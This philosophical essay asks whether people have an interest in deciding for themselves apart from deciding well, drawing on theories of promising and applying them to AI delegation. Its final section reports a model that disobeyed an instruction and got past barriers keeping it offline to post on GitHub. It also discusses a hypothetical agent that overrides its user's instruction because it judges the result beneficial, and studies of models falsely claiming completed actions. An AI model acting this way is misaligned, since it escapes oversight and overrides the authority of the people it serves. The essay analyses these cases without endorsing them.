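# Whether people have an interest in deciding for themselves, apart from deciding well, when AI could decide

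## The difference between who decides and how well

People sometimes want to make a choice themselves even when someone else would make it better. In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures given at Oxford in the 1980s, the American philosopher Scanlon (2024) gave the example of wanting to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, though he granted that she would be more likely to get something she liked if she picked it. He wanted to choose it because a gift has a special meaning when it comes from his own thoughts about her and the occasion. That reason would still hold if the alternative were an AI shopping agent that had her whole purchase history and would choose at least as well as he could.

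Moral and political philosophers ask whether people have an interest in deciding for themselves that is distinct from their interest in good decisions, and AI has made the question practical. When people decide better than machines, the quality of the results is reason enough to keep people in charge. Anyone who still wants human control when an AI decides as well or better needs another reason. Some philosophers think the interest in deciding is itself that reason. Others think people want control only for the sake of other goods, such as safety or accountability.

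Surveys show that people want some control over decisions, but they don't settle why. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would hand to an AI that could do all of the work. Respondents handed over the whole task in 15 per cent of the ratings and none of it in 16 per cent. Many wanted to split the job. One would let the AI find free times for an appointment but have it "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". That respondent may care about making the final decision, or may just expect the AI to pick a bad time. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with 0.47 points more automation on a five-point scale, while each extra point of worry about a less fulfilling life was associated with only 0.08 points less. Much of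 the apparent wish to decide for oneself could therefore be distrust of the AI.

### Authority, control, accuracy and delegation

Decision authority is the standing to settle what should be done, so that others ought to act on a person's decision because that person made it. A homeowner has this authority when she tells a painter to paint her kitchen white. The painter ought to use white even if he thinks, rightly, that grey would suit the room better. Effective control is the power to make an outcome follow one's decision, with or without a right to do so. If the painter uses grey while the homeowner is at work, she had authority over the colour but lacked control of it. A neighbour who guesses her password and changes her paint order has control of the colour but no authority to choose it.

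Decision accuracy is how often decisions match the option best supported by reasons that apply no matter who decides. If a woman likes blue, that is a reason to choose the blue scarf whoever buys it. The fact that her husband picked the scarf may mean a lot to the couple, but it doesn't count towards accuracy because it depends on who chose. A person can also judge accurately without having authority or control. A football spectator watching a slow-motion replay may judge an offside better than the referee, but the referee's wrong call still stands.

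Delegation means letting another decide on one's behalf while keeping the standing to take the decision back. Scanlon imagines letting better-informed friends order for him at an exotic restaurant. He could still call the waiter over and change his dish. People can only delegate decisions over which they have some authority, but delegation doesn't require that the decision be made well (the friends may order badly) or that it can still be changed in practice (the kitchen may already have started). In *The Nature of Rights*, Raz (1988) explains how this standing can be passed on. An employee has a duty to follow the employer's instructions about the job. The employer can give a supervisor the power to instruct, and the employee's duty to obey the supervisor then rests on the employer's right. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that books a customer's flight acts on the customer's standing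 and needs none of its own.

Writers on AI often want people to have both authority and control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is a paper on meaningful human control, the requirement that people, and not only machines, stay in control of and responsible for what an automated system does. The paper gives people final authority over crucial choices, on the condition that their choices really shape the outcome. An official who signs off on an AI's verdicts but cannot stop them would not meet that condition.

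The word "autonomy" covers even more. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2022) found that some policy documents use it to mean freedom from manipulation, while others use it to mean human decision-making power. She separates authenticity (having beliefs and values that are one's own) from agency (being able to act on them with meaningful options). An honest AI that took over someone's decisions could reduce their agency while leaving their authenticity intact.

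### What an interest is, and when it binds others

For Raz, a person's interest is an aspect of that person's well-being. An interest does not automatically give anyone else a duty, and serving it may be only a kindness. On his definition, a person has a right when, other things being equal, one of her interests is a sufficient reason for holding another person to be under a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights adds that such a duty has a direction, meaning that it is owed to someone in particular. For example, an employer owes wages to the worker, not to everyone.

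Raz's own example is a right to walk on one's hands. Doing so improves hardly anyone's life, but the right comes from a more general interest in being free to do as one wishes. A right to decide would presumably work the same way, since it would have to cover poor and pointless decisions as well as good ones. Anyone who defends it therefore has to show that deciding makes a life go better and that this matters enough to put others under a duty. Taylor (2013), reviewing David Owens's book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, reports that Owens posits an "authority interest", which the power to accept promises serves by giving one person authority over what another is obliged to do. Applying the term to medicine or politics stretches it to cover a wider interest in deciding.

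People can value control for its results. A diner usually orders for himself because he knows what he likes. Scanlon calls this the predictive or instrumental value of choice, and he points out that it depends on whether the diner is sober and knows the cuisine, and on how good the other ways of choosing are. Once an AI predicts the diner's tastes better than he does, his wish for a good dinner becomes a reason to let the AI order.

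Scanlon describes two further values of choice that do not depend on better outcomes. A choice has demonstrative value when the result shows something about the chooser, such as their taste, memory or care. For this reason, Scanlon would rather write his own lectures even if a talented graduate student might write better ones. A choice has symbolic value when people normally make it for themselves, so that losing it would mark someone as less than competent.

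Demonstrative value gives the husband a reason to choose the gift himself that no shopping agent can remove. It is less clear how far this supports an interest in *authority*. Raz describes a man deeply attached to his dog. The attachment comforts him, as tranquillizers could, but it is also part of what makes his life good. Similarly, the husband's choosing is part of the gift. He wants to be the one who chooses it, but he need not want anybody to be under an obligation to him. His authority is at issue only if he has a complaint against someone who interferes, such as a shop assistant who quietly swaps his scarf for a nicer one.

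### Holding accuracy equal

If a human and an AI would decide equally well, any reason to prefer the human must come from something other than accuracy. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human reasoning, includes survey questions that make similar comparisons between AIs. In one, respondents suppose that several AIs make correct decisions equally often and say whether they can imagine still preferring the one that reasons as people do. Another question instead fixes how often each AI matches what the respondent would decide with enough time and information. This differs from how often the AI is correct, because a person's considered choice may be wrong. Since both questions compare one AI with another, the answers don't show whether respondents would rather decide for themselves.

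Two decision-makers can also be right equally often but differ in how serious their mistakes are. If a doctor and an AI were each right 90 times in 100, but only the AI's errors were fatal, preferring the doctor would still be a preference for better results.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that people should direct research even if AI does the main work of science better than human researchers do, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort. They assume only that AI is more competent, not that it would act on human values.

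If the AI is better, keeping a decision has a price, and a simple formula gives its size. Let p be the probability that the person decides rightly, q the probability that the AI does, V the value of a right decision (with a wrong one worth nothing) and A the value to the person of deciding. Keeping the decision is worth pV + A on average, and handing it over is worth qV. The person should keep it if

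A > (q − p)V.

Suppose a person has a probability p = 0.85 of deciding well, an AI has a probability q = 0.95, and a good decision is worth V = 100. If deciding for oneself has a separate value A, the person's own decision is worth 85 + A and the AI's is worth 95, so the person's is worth more only if A exceeds 10. If p and q are equal, any positive A is enough. Higher stakes raise the threshold, to 100 if V is 1,000, but they do not automatically favour the AI, because A may rise too. Scanlon, for example, cares more about choosing his career than about choosing his furniture.

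The formula is a sketch that treats all mistakes as equally bad and leaves out the time and worry that deciding takes. A can be negative, as when Scanlon would prefer not to be the one who chooses between a friend and a stranger for a job. People also disagree about its size. Some drivers regard pressure to wear a seat belt as a serious loss of choice, while Scanlon considers it trivial. He observes that people therefore use a "normalized" value in moral arguments about rules and institutions, a rough common estimate of how much a kind of choice matters.

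Its largest omission concerns rights. Suppose choosing the kitchen's colour herself is worth 2 to the homeowner, and the painter's better eye for colour is worth 10. By the formula, she should let him choose, but that does not entitle him to choose without her agreement. Raz argues that duties have pre-emptive force, meaning that a duty replaces some of the reasons that would otherwise count instead of being weighed alongside them. The painter's duty is a small one, but it still bars him from doing the calculation himself and acting on the result. If people have a right to decide, they can use the formula to settle whether to delegate, but nobody else can use it to justify taking the decision away from them.

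Raz denies that rights override every other consideration based on individual interests, and he thinks that strong enough opposing reasons can show that there is no right in the first place. Settling whether an interest in deciding is strong enough to ground a right therefore still requires weighing reasons. Someone who doubts that people have this interest can accept Raz's whole account of duties and reply that safety or accountability grounds the right instead.

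### Rival explanations

Setting p equal to q on paper leaves several other explanations of the wish to decide. A case supports an authority interest only if the wish survives all of these:

- Doubt about the AI's accuracy. People may not believe the stated figure, or not believe that it applies to them. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), a study of how people allocate tasks between workers and AI, the scheme for coding participants' reasons for or against asking an AI to help has one code for wanting to decide oneself, another for thinking that people should decide such things and a third for expecting the AI to get them wrong. A single answer could receive all three.
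- Correction of errors. An AI that is right 95 times in 100 is wrong five times, and somebody has to notice. Heidari and Mohseni add that accuracy so far does not guarantee accuracy in new areas, and that a check must not rest wholly on the system under check. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point to radiologists, who can see that a patient is not holding their breath during an MRI scan and pause it. AI systems mostly give their users no comparable sign of failure. All this speaks for a human override, and it does so for the sake of results.
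- Accountability. Professions can sanction their members, and members stake their reputations on what they claim. Heidari and Mohseni note that neither holds of present AI systems, though their developers can answer for them. If a complaint disappears once some person or company must answer for the AI's decisions, it was about accountability.
- Keeping skills. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI's prompts and did significantly worse once the prompts stopped. People might keep deciding simply to stay in practice; in the formula, delegating now lowers p later. Not every lost skill matters, though. On the same authors' view, a programmer who depends on an AI assistant may have no problem if the two together write better code.
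- Equality among people. Losing a choice can rank a person below those who keep theirs, which is what Scanlon's symbolic value is about. An AI that outperformed everyone and decided for everyone would not single anybody out in this way, although the people who owned or configured it might stand above the rest.

Heidari and Mohseni write that if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and aligned with human ends, the argument from error correction would weigh less, but the intrinsic value of understanding and a society's self-determination would weigh as much as before. Of these two, only self-determination bears directly on who decides, since a person can understand a decision without having made it.

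### Whose interest it is

The person whose life is at issue is the most familiar holder of an interest in deciding. Scanlon treats it as a fair starting point for moral argument that what people wear and whom they live with should depend on their own choices, and that choosing what others wear or eat matters much less.

Decisions about hiring or parole were never the job applicant's or the prisoner's to make, so an AI that takes them over does not take them from those people. If they lose anything when the AI is as accurate as the human it replaces, it must be something like being judged by a fellow human, and whether they have an interest in that needs a separate argument.

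Some people, such as doctors and judges, decide for others. Buijsman and colleagues study this group and observe that research on AI-supported decisions has tended to focus on the people affected. Doctors and judges may well have a stake in exercising their judgment. But Raz notes that company directors and guardians hold their rights as agents, and that those rights reflect the interests of the people or bodies they act for. The trade-off also changes when someone decides for others. In the anniversary case, the husband both enjoys A and accepts the risk of a worse present. When a judge keeps a decision that an AI would get right more often, the judge enjoys A, but the defendant bears the loss of (q − p)V.

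## A promise the promisee never relied on

Philosophers have argued most explicitly for an interest in authority when writing about promises. Scanlon gave a well-known test case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A spendthrift friend asks for a loan and promises to pay it back. The lender doesn't believe him, but accepts the promise to avoid humiliating him. Taylor considers a version of this "profligate pal" case in which the lender also doesn't care about the money, or would even be better off without it. Suppose that months later the friend has the cash and wonders whether to repay.

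If the borrower keeps the money, nobody will be disappointed, because the lender expected nothing and made no plans that depended on it. Yet "because I promised" would still make sense of a decision to repay, and Taylor points out that it might be the only reason that would. This suggests that the promise binds him. If so, keeping the money wrongs the lender without harming any of the lender's interests. David Owens calls this a bare wronging.

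A loan is an awkward example, because a borrower presumably owes the money whether or not he adds a promise. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, describes another case from Owens's book. An anthropologist called Maklay promises not to photograph a Malay man who fears that he would lose his soul if photographed. Maklay photographs him while he sleeps, and nobody ever finds out. Owens thinks that Maklay has wronged the man without harming him. This case involves no debt, but the man did care about not being photographed, so anyone who counts going against a strong wish as a harm will say that Maklay also harmed him.

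### From information to authority

Most philosophers have assumed that people want promises because they want to know what others will do. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, calls this the information interest and argues that it can't explain why promises bind. Suppose a woman will enjoy a party only if her neighbour stays away. He tells her that he won't be there, because his doctor says a vaccine will keep him in bed for the next 48 hours. This may reassure her more than a promise would, since it holds even if he changes his mind. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, the neighbour perhaps ought to warn her, but he can still go. A promise would oblige him to stay away, even though it would give her no more information than the medical report does.

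A speaker can also give the information without taking on the obligation. Someone might tell the organiser of a demonstration that he has decided to come and that she can sensibly plan on it, but that he isn't promising. She can then rely on what he says even though he has no duty to turn up.

The philosopher David Hume thought people needed promises because they were too selfish to count on one another's gratitude. Owens asks what would happen if everyone gave proper weight to other people's interests. They could coordinate just by announcing their plans. If promises would still matter to them, it must be for some reason other than the information promises convey.

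He answers that a promise gives the promisee authority over whether the promisor must keep it. When a man promises his colleague a lift home, she gains the right to decide whether he has to drive her. Suppose he then learns that she is unfit and that the walk would do her good. If he had only announced a plan, this might be reason enough to change it. Because he promised, he must drive her if she insists, even if her reasons are bad.

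This also accounts for some of the rules of promising. Nobody can promise by accident, because a promisor gives up some of his authority over his own life, and only he can do that. The colleague can refuse the promise, perhaps because she doesn't want to owe him a favour. Once she has accepted it, she can release him. But her authority has limits. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens imagines someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend and suffers a fairly serious injury just before the trip. If the injury justifies staying at home, the promise no longer binds him and he doesn't wrong the friend by not going.

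The argument so far shows that promises transfer authority, but not that anyone wants authority for its own sake. To show that, Owens describes a driver who is happy to say he will give the lift but doesn't want to promise. He expects to change his plans only if something comes up that would lead his passenger to release him anyway, so promising would make no difference to what he did. He still prefers not to promise, because he wants his own judgment to settle what he ought to do. Owens distinguishes this from wanting control, since a smoker who knows he will probably fail to quit can still insist that the decision is his.

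The driver's case comes close to an equal-accuracy comparison, since he and his passenger would decide alike. But his reluctance has other possible explanations. In one version of the story he despises his passenger's fondness for giving orders, so he may mainly object to her ranking above him. He also wants to keep authority over himself, whereas a promisee gains authority over somebody else. Owens links the two kinds of authority by pointing out that one person's decisions can depend on another's. Waiting at the office makes sense for the passenger only if the driver is going to take her home, so if she wants to make her own decisions, she has reason to want a say in his. This explains why she might want authority over the lift, though it makes that authority sound useful to her as well as valuable in itself.

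The profligate pal case supports the theory less directly than one might expect. The lender accepts the promise out of tact, not because he wants authority over his friend, and Owens uses the case only against the information theory. He pairs it with another of Scanlon's examples, in which a daughter accepts her mother's promise of a sewing machine only to avoid giving offence. Owens grants that no authority interest explains her acceptance. People use promises for many purposes, but his claim is about why promising exists at all.

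### An interest in the breach being a wrong

Taylor explains that in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) Owens takes the authority interest to be the promisee's interest in a breach counting as a wrong if he says so. The lender gets this as soon as he accepts the promise, and he still has it if the friend spends the money on a holiday instead of repaying him. Spending the money wrongs the lender but leaves his authority interest intact. If the interest were in having promises kept, every broken promise would damage it, and no breach would be a bare wronging.

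This makes it harder to see why the friend should repay. In a passage from the book that Bennett quotes, Owens says that the value lies in the power to create the obligation, not in the act that discharges it. It is good for people to be able to accept binding promises, and that is enough to make sense of keeping one even when keeping it does no good. The example of the lift shows why someone might accept this. If the driver's promise lapsed whenever driving did the passenger no good, the decision would really belong to whoever could best judge what was good for her, rather than to her.

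The authority interest is one of several that Owens calls normative interests. These are interests in what people are obliged or allowed to do, and in when others may fairly blame them, as distinct from interests in what actually happens. Taylor lists three others:

- A permissive interest, which consent serves. Bennett retells Owens's example of a conference speaker who announces her name and topic so that anyone in the wrong room can leave. By agreeing to their going, she makes it the case that they don't wrong her.
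- A remissive interest in controlling when blame for a wrong is still warranted. Forgiveness serves this interest.
- Deontic interests in having relationships, such as friendship, that consist partly of obligations. People want friends who owe them loyalty, and not just friends who happen to be loyal.

Promising, consenting and forgiving all involve a declaration that changes what people owe one another or how others may respond to a wrong. Bennett quotes Owens's remark that normative powers are "machines for manufacturing bare wrongings". Commands are normative powers too, but Bennett notes that the book doesn't deal with authoritative directives, so its theory would have to be extended to cover an AI agent that disobeys an instruction.

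### What else could bind the friend

Scanlon grounds promises in expectations. Under his Principle F, which Owens quotes in full, a person must do what he has deliberately led someone else to expect if he knows that the other wants to be assured of it and both know what he is doing. He is excused if he has a special justification or the other person agrees to let him off. The principle applies only if he has good reason to believe that the assurance has worked. The profligate pal has no such reason, so the principle doesn't oblige him to repay. An uncomfortable consequence is that people with a long record of broken promises would find it harder to bind themselves, and so would have less to answer for when they broke the next one.

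Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, make a similar point with Albert, an unfaithful husband who promises his wife, Berta, that he will stop. She gives him one last chance but tells him she isn't convinced. If he has another affair, he can hardly defend himself by saying that she never believed him. Friedrich and Southwood conclude that a promisor invites the other person's trust and must not betray it once she accepts the invitation. She may be able to accept it without believing him.

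If Friedrich and Southwood are right, the lender's disbelief is no reason to think there is an authority interest, because he too could have accepted an invitation to trust. His indifference is a harder problem for them, because they hold that we can trust someone to do something only if it matters to us. If the lender truly doesn't care about the money, an invitation to trust can't explain why the friend must repay it, so they would have to say that the friend made no binding promise.

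They also offer two counterexamples to Owens. Henry, who can't find a wife, gives the matchmaker Indira absolute authority to choose one for him, and then ignores her choice. She may think him foolish, but they deny that this wrongs her as breaking a promise would. Owens could answer that Henry only delegated the decision. If Henry can take it back without wronging Indira, he never gave her the kind of authority that a promisee has. Their other example is harder for Owens to answer. Emily promises her dying husband Frank that she will make peace with their daughter, and he thanks her and dies. Giving Frank authority over what she does seems pointless, since both know he won't be there to use it. Owens might say that Frank had the right to release her in that last moment and chose not to, but that right seems to be a very small part of what matters about a deathbed promise.

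Practice theorists look beyond the two people involved. Hume thought that promising was a useful convention and that breaking promises threatens it. The American philosopher John Rawls thought the wrong was unfairness, because a person who benefits from a just practice ought to do his part in it. Either theory can explain why the friend should repay someone who doesn't want the money. Rawls's theory also applies to Maklay's secret photograph, since cheating can be unfair even if it never weakens anyone's confidence in promises. Taylor objects that a broken promise wrongs the promisee in particular. On a practice theory, the friend seems to wrong everyone who keeps the practice going, and the lender is just one of them.

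The philosopher Seana Shiffrin comes closest to Owens. On her account, a promisor transfers to the promisee his own right to decide whether to do the promised thing. When the friend keeps the money, he takes back a decision that now belongs to the lender, whatever the lender expected. Owens observes that Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke compared promising to a transfer of property without explaining why people would want to make such transfers. Shiffrin's explanation, as the legal philosopher Murphy reports it in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, is that intimate relationships would be impossible without the power to promise. Murphy isn't convinced, because he thinks concern for each other's interests might be enough. If Shiffrin is right, people need the authority that promises give for the sake of their relationships, so she doesn't have to claim that they also want it for itself.

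### Wrongs that come from rules

Taylor argues that bare wrongings would exist even if nobody had an authority interest. People can follow a social practice together only if they can see whether others are following it, so its rules must concern visible conduct. The rules must also be fairly general, because people learn them from regular behaviour and unusual situations don't come up often enough to form a pattern. General rules will sometimes fit a particular case badly. Her example, taken from Owens's book, is a father who has lost interest in his adult children and stops keeping in touch. Taylor adds that the children don't mind and nobody else cares. He still fails in a father's duty as people generally understand it, because that duty has no exception for fathers like him. A rule that borrowers must keep their promises could bind the profligate pal in the same way.

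Owens can't easily dismiss this, because he needs a similar move. He concedes that the daughter has no interest in being able to demand a sewing machine, and the lender seems to have no more interest in being able to demand his money. If the promises made to them bind, it must be because the power to accept promises serves people's authority interests *in general*. Taylor can make the same argument about coordination.

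Owens's best reply is that only an authority interest explains details of promising, such as why the promisee can release the promisor. A practice theorist can answer that promisees usually know best whether they still need what they were promised. This is Scanlon's instrumental value of choice, which does not support a separate interest in deciding. The driver who knows that his colleague would benefit from the walk seems to be an exception, but a rule that let promisors judge such things for themselves would be easy to abuse. Taylor thinks the advantages of positing normative interests may be slightly narrower than Owens suggests.

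Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, deny that promises can produce bare wrongings. They argue that every binding promise has a point, meaning a reason the promisor already had to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake. On their view, the promise multiplies the strength of this reason, r, by some number k greater than 1, and also shields the reason from some competing reasons. If r is zero, kr is zero too, and the promise creates no obligation. For a bare wronging to be possible, the promise would have to add some amount c to r instead, so that an obligation of strength c remains even when r is zero.

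They support multiplication by comparing small promises with large ones. A promise to pass on someone's regards creates a very weak obligation, so if every promise added the same amount, c would have to be tiny. Yet when a woman promises her imprisoned friend to look after the friend's daughter, her obligations may change greatly. But Owens need not accept that c is constant. It could grow with the authority that the promise transfers, and a say over who will care for a child is much more authority than a say over whether someone passes on a greeting.

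Their examples of pointless promises are more persuasive. Leo promises Karen a model ship because she shares his hobby. She later loses all interest in ships and would only let the model gather dust, but she demands it anyway. Riedener and Schwind think Leo can ignore her. Owens accepts that promises carry unspoken conditions, so he could say that Leo's promise lapsed when Karen lost interest. In another example, the promise is pointless from the start. Yuri tells Zora that there is no reason to count the blades of grass in his garden, then promises her that he will count them. Riedener and Schwind say that he hasn't even made a real promise.

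Riedener and Schwind think the profligate pal owes nothing if repaying would do nothing for the lender. But they allow that many things can give a promise a point. Two people who promise each other to exercise, for example, may each just want someone to feel bad towards if they don't. Riedener and Schwind also suggest that a person might have an interest in deciding whether others must do something, provided those others already have a reason to do it for that person's sake. Owens's remark about the sewing machine fits this, since he thinks a daughter who doesn't want the machine has no interest in being able to demand it. This narrower authority interest would give nobody a stake in Yuri's grass, but it could still give people a stake in decisions that affect their own lives.

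### Whether the interest is real

Murphy agrees with Hume that promises depend on a useful convention, and he doubts that people have any natural power to bind themselves. He does accept a duty in the following case. Macdonald, standing on a cliff, lowers a rope to Jones, whom the tide is about to trap on the beach. Jones waits for the rope instead of running for the cliff path. Macdonald must not now drop it, because of what he has done to Jones's chances of survival. Tadros's *Appropriate Normative Powers* defines a normative power as one that alters rights and duties *directly*. To be an exercise of such a power, a promise would have to bind even if it left the promisee's situation unchanged.

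Raz explains that power by arguing that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Murphy objects that something isn't so just because it would be good if it were. People may cooperate more if they *believe* that promises bind, but they can believe this whether or not it is true. He also thinks that the benefits appear only when one considers everyone's promises together, as a legislator would. In his example, the farmers Bert and Kurt agree on a Sunday to help each other with the harvest on Monday and Tuesday. Later that day Kurt learns that his nephew can help him, so he calls the deal off. Bert hasn't turned down any other help. If Kurt were held to the deal, he would lose a day's work. Bert may be disappointed that Kurt called it off, but he is no worse off than he was that morning.

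Owens would say that Bert has lost something, because Kurt has ignored Bert's right to decide. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether Bert has an authority interest. Murphy writes that he doesn't believe he has such an interest himself.

Murphy gives a different reason for setting Owens's theory aside. Owens infers that an obligation exists if it is desirable and a social practice recognises it. According to Murphy, Owens can infer this only because he thinks that having an obligation implies nothing about what a person ought to do. Murphy is asking about powers that do change what people ought to do. This matters beyond promises, because a person with decision authority can change what others ought to do. If Murphy reads Owens correctly, then on Owens's theory the lender's authority makes the friend's default a wrong, but it doesn't follow that the friend ought to repay.

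Murphy discusses a possible defense of arguing from what would be good. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that people might have rights partly because a world in which they have them is intrinsically better. Nagel admitted that nobody could prove there is an afterlife this way, but he thought the argument might work for moral conclusions. Murphy answers that he can't separate the judgment that such rights would be better from the judgment that people already have them. The same doubt applies to promises. Someone who values having a say over a promised lift may already be assuming that she has a right to that say.

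This is close to the worry that Owens posits the interest only to explain the obligations it is supposed to support. In a line Taylor quotes, Owens says he will establish normative interests by showing how they fit into a theory with "a certain overall explanatory power". Scientists defend unobserved causes in a similar way, but they can usually look for other effects of the cause. Bennett acknowledges the suspicion of circularity and defends a more modest reading, on which Owens wants to make talk of obligation intelligible, not to prove it justified. He also points out that Owens ties normative interests to ordinary ones, since having a normative power benefits a person only if it makes some difference to their life.

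Bennett says a sceptic could argue that broken promises usually harm someone, so people may react strongly even to the rare one that doesn't. That would explain why the profligate pal's default seems wrong even if it isn't. Bennett leans towards Owens's view, "at least up to a point", because he gives considerable weight to how people reason when they think seriously about real situations. The reluctant driver is better evidence, since his wish to keep the decision doesn't depend on agreeing that a harmless breach is wrong.

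## An AI agent that disobeys an instruction and does no harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that one of its models had disobeyed an instruction while working on a public contest in training small language models. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead it followed the contest's rules and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, after getting past barriers meant to keep it offline. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

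The post was useful but not harmless, because a model that can get out of a closed environment is dangerous whatever it does outside. OpenAI was also both the developer and the user, so it is hard to say who could have wronged whom. A different case avoids both problems. Suppose an engineer at a small firm pays a developer to use an agent, and the developer assures its customers that they decide where their results go. She tells the agent to post its results only to the firm's Slack, and it agrees. It then also posts them to GitHub, using access it already has, because it correctly judges that other people will benefit. The post reveals no secrets and credits the firm. When the engineer finds out, she doesn't mind, because she gave the instruction only out of habit.

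The other contestants have no complaint, because they gained. If anyone has a complaint, it is the engineer. She lost nothing she cared about, so the wrong would be a bare wronging, like the profligate pal's failure to repay.

The agent must also have disobeyed her, not just lost track of her instruction. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) argue in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* that true disobedience requires some understanding of the instruction, and that anything less is only a failure to conform. The difference matters in practice because OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. In the engineer's case, we assume that the agent still remembered her instruction and acted against it.

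### The engineer as promisee

The agent told the engineer that it would post only to Slack. If that was a promise, its judgment about the benefits of GitHub was irrelevant, however good it was. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens gives the example of a promise to meet someone, where the person who was promised gets to decide whether rain is a good enough reason for the other not to go. Similarly, the agent could have told the engineer about the benefit to other contestants and asked her to change the instruction, but the decision was hers.

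The developer's assurance could put the engineer in the same position even if the agent had never replied. By telling customers that they decide where their results go, the developer takes on a duty to each of them, which each can waive by telling the agent to post wherever it chooses. In both versions she has authority whether or not she uses it well.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying Owens's theory to AI. Its starting case is a chat assistant that serves a whole team in one channel. Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it says it will. Before the agenda is final, a colleague writes "don't book it". Earlier research on conflicting instructions ranked the instructions or the users, and the higher-ranked one won. Wei and colleagues argue that ranking doesn't fit this case, because the colleague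 is trying to release the assistant from its promise to Alice rather than compete with her instruction, and his rank doesn't settle whether he can. Alice's manager may be unable to release it, while a junior colleague can if Alice has left the decision to him.

They call the power to release a promise "standing", and they define it formally. A commitment c consists of an agent A, a creditor y (the person to whom A made the promise), a condition φ and an action α that A owes y once φ holds. If π is the policy of whoever operates the assistant, the people with standing over c are

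St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}.

This definition separates authority from information. If a colleague reports that Alice no longer wants the room, his report doesn't cancel the promise, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask her. If he says that the room will be closed that day, he needs no authority, because anyone can supply evidence, though the assistant should check it. If Alice cancels and he then writes "go ahead after all", he can't revive the promise.

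Wei and colleagues tested six language models on simulated channels of this kind. Without a policy on who may cancel, two of the more capable models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when a colleague of Alice's rank directly told them to. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake and went ahead in 69 per cent of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. It acknowledged her message, then booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda was final. Five of the six models also acted on a colleague's "go ahead after all" in at least 67 per cent of runs.

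Different remedies worked for the two mistakes. A one-paragraph policy cut the rate at which Qwen3.8-27B dropped promises because someone without the authority to cancel them said to, from 64 to 21 per cent, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate from 28 to 1 per cent. The policy did little to stop models from going ahead after Alice had cancelled, and it made one of them worse. Having the assistant keep a written record of its promises stopped that mistake in four of five models. So a model can have the right rule about who decides and still fail to act on it because it has lost track of what that person decided.

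The experiments measure how well models follow the rule that the promise is Alice's to release, but Wei and colleagues don't argue that she has an interest in deciding. Another explanation for the rule is that Alice usually knows better than her colleagues whether she still needs a room. Wei and colleagues also allow the operator to let other people cancel. When the operator had no policy, they thought that whether a manager may cancel had no single answer, and they left such cases out of nearly all their scores. Alice's company may therefore have given her authority over the booking for convenience, and could give it to somebody else.

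### Whether software can promise

The analogy assumes that the agent, or someone behind it, made a promise. On Owens's account, a person who breaches an obligation is open to blame, resentment and guilt unless he has an excuse. If it makes no sense to blame software, it has no obligations in this sense, and saying "I will" can't create one. Philosophers disagree about whether blaming software makes sense. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) contrasts accommodating views, on which a system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality and normative judgment, with sceptical views, on which present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

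The agent's reply could also be less than a promise in the ordinary sense. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines a promise in Promise Theory, a branch of computing, as a one-sided statement of intent that implies no obligation. Machines can coordinate with such statements, much as Owens's considerate people could coordinate by announcing their plans. But if the agent only stated an intention to use Slack, the engineer learned its plan without gaining any authority.

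Agents sometimes promise what they cannot do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study replies such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. They gave several models 293 requests for things such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models made promises they couldn't keep, or claimed to have done things they hadn't, in 45.9 per cent of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent. When the request was impossible, telling the small models how they were set up nearly halved their failures.

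A person who breaks a promise could usually have kept it, but Tang and colleagues point out that the agent's set-up determines in advance whether it can keep a promise. The people who deploy the agent choose that set-up, so it is more plausible that they, or the developer, made the promise than that the software did.

Treating the developer as the one who promised saves the analogy but narrows it. The engineer's authority is then over what the developer owes her, and its extent depends on what the developer said. If the developer guaranteed that customers would decide where results go, it broke its promise to her when the agent posted to GitHub. If it promised only to train the agent carefully, and did so, it kept its promise. Owens (2026) also notes in *Authority and Agreement* that some philosophers doubt whether anyone can make an agreement with a firm, a question he sets aside. And some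 users have no promise from anyone. If the engineer had downloaded a free model with no assurance from anyone and run it on her own computer, the post would have been a malfunction, and she would have been wronged no more than if her printer had used the wrong tray.

### Control that nobody promised

A developer could avoid any such duty by promising nothing. It could advertise and sell an agent that decides for itself where to post, and a customer who bought it would have no grounds for complaint if it posted to GitHub. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on promises makes the general point that people don't have to make promises but must keep the ones they make.

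People who call for human control of AI usually want more than this. They think developers must leave certain decisions to people whether or not the developers have agreed to. The authority interest doesn't support this view. It explains why it is good for people to be able to accept promises, but it gives nobody a right to receive one, just as the colleague who wants a lift home can't insist that the driver promise to take her. The analogy therefore supports human control only where somebody has given an assurance, and doesn't establish a general right to it.

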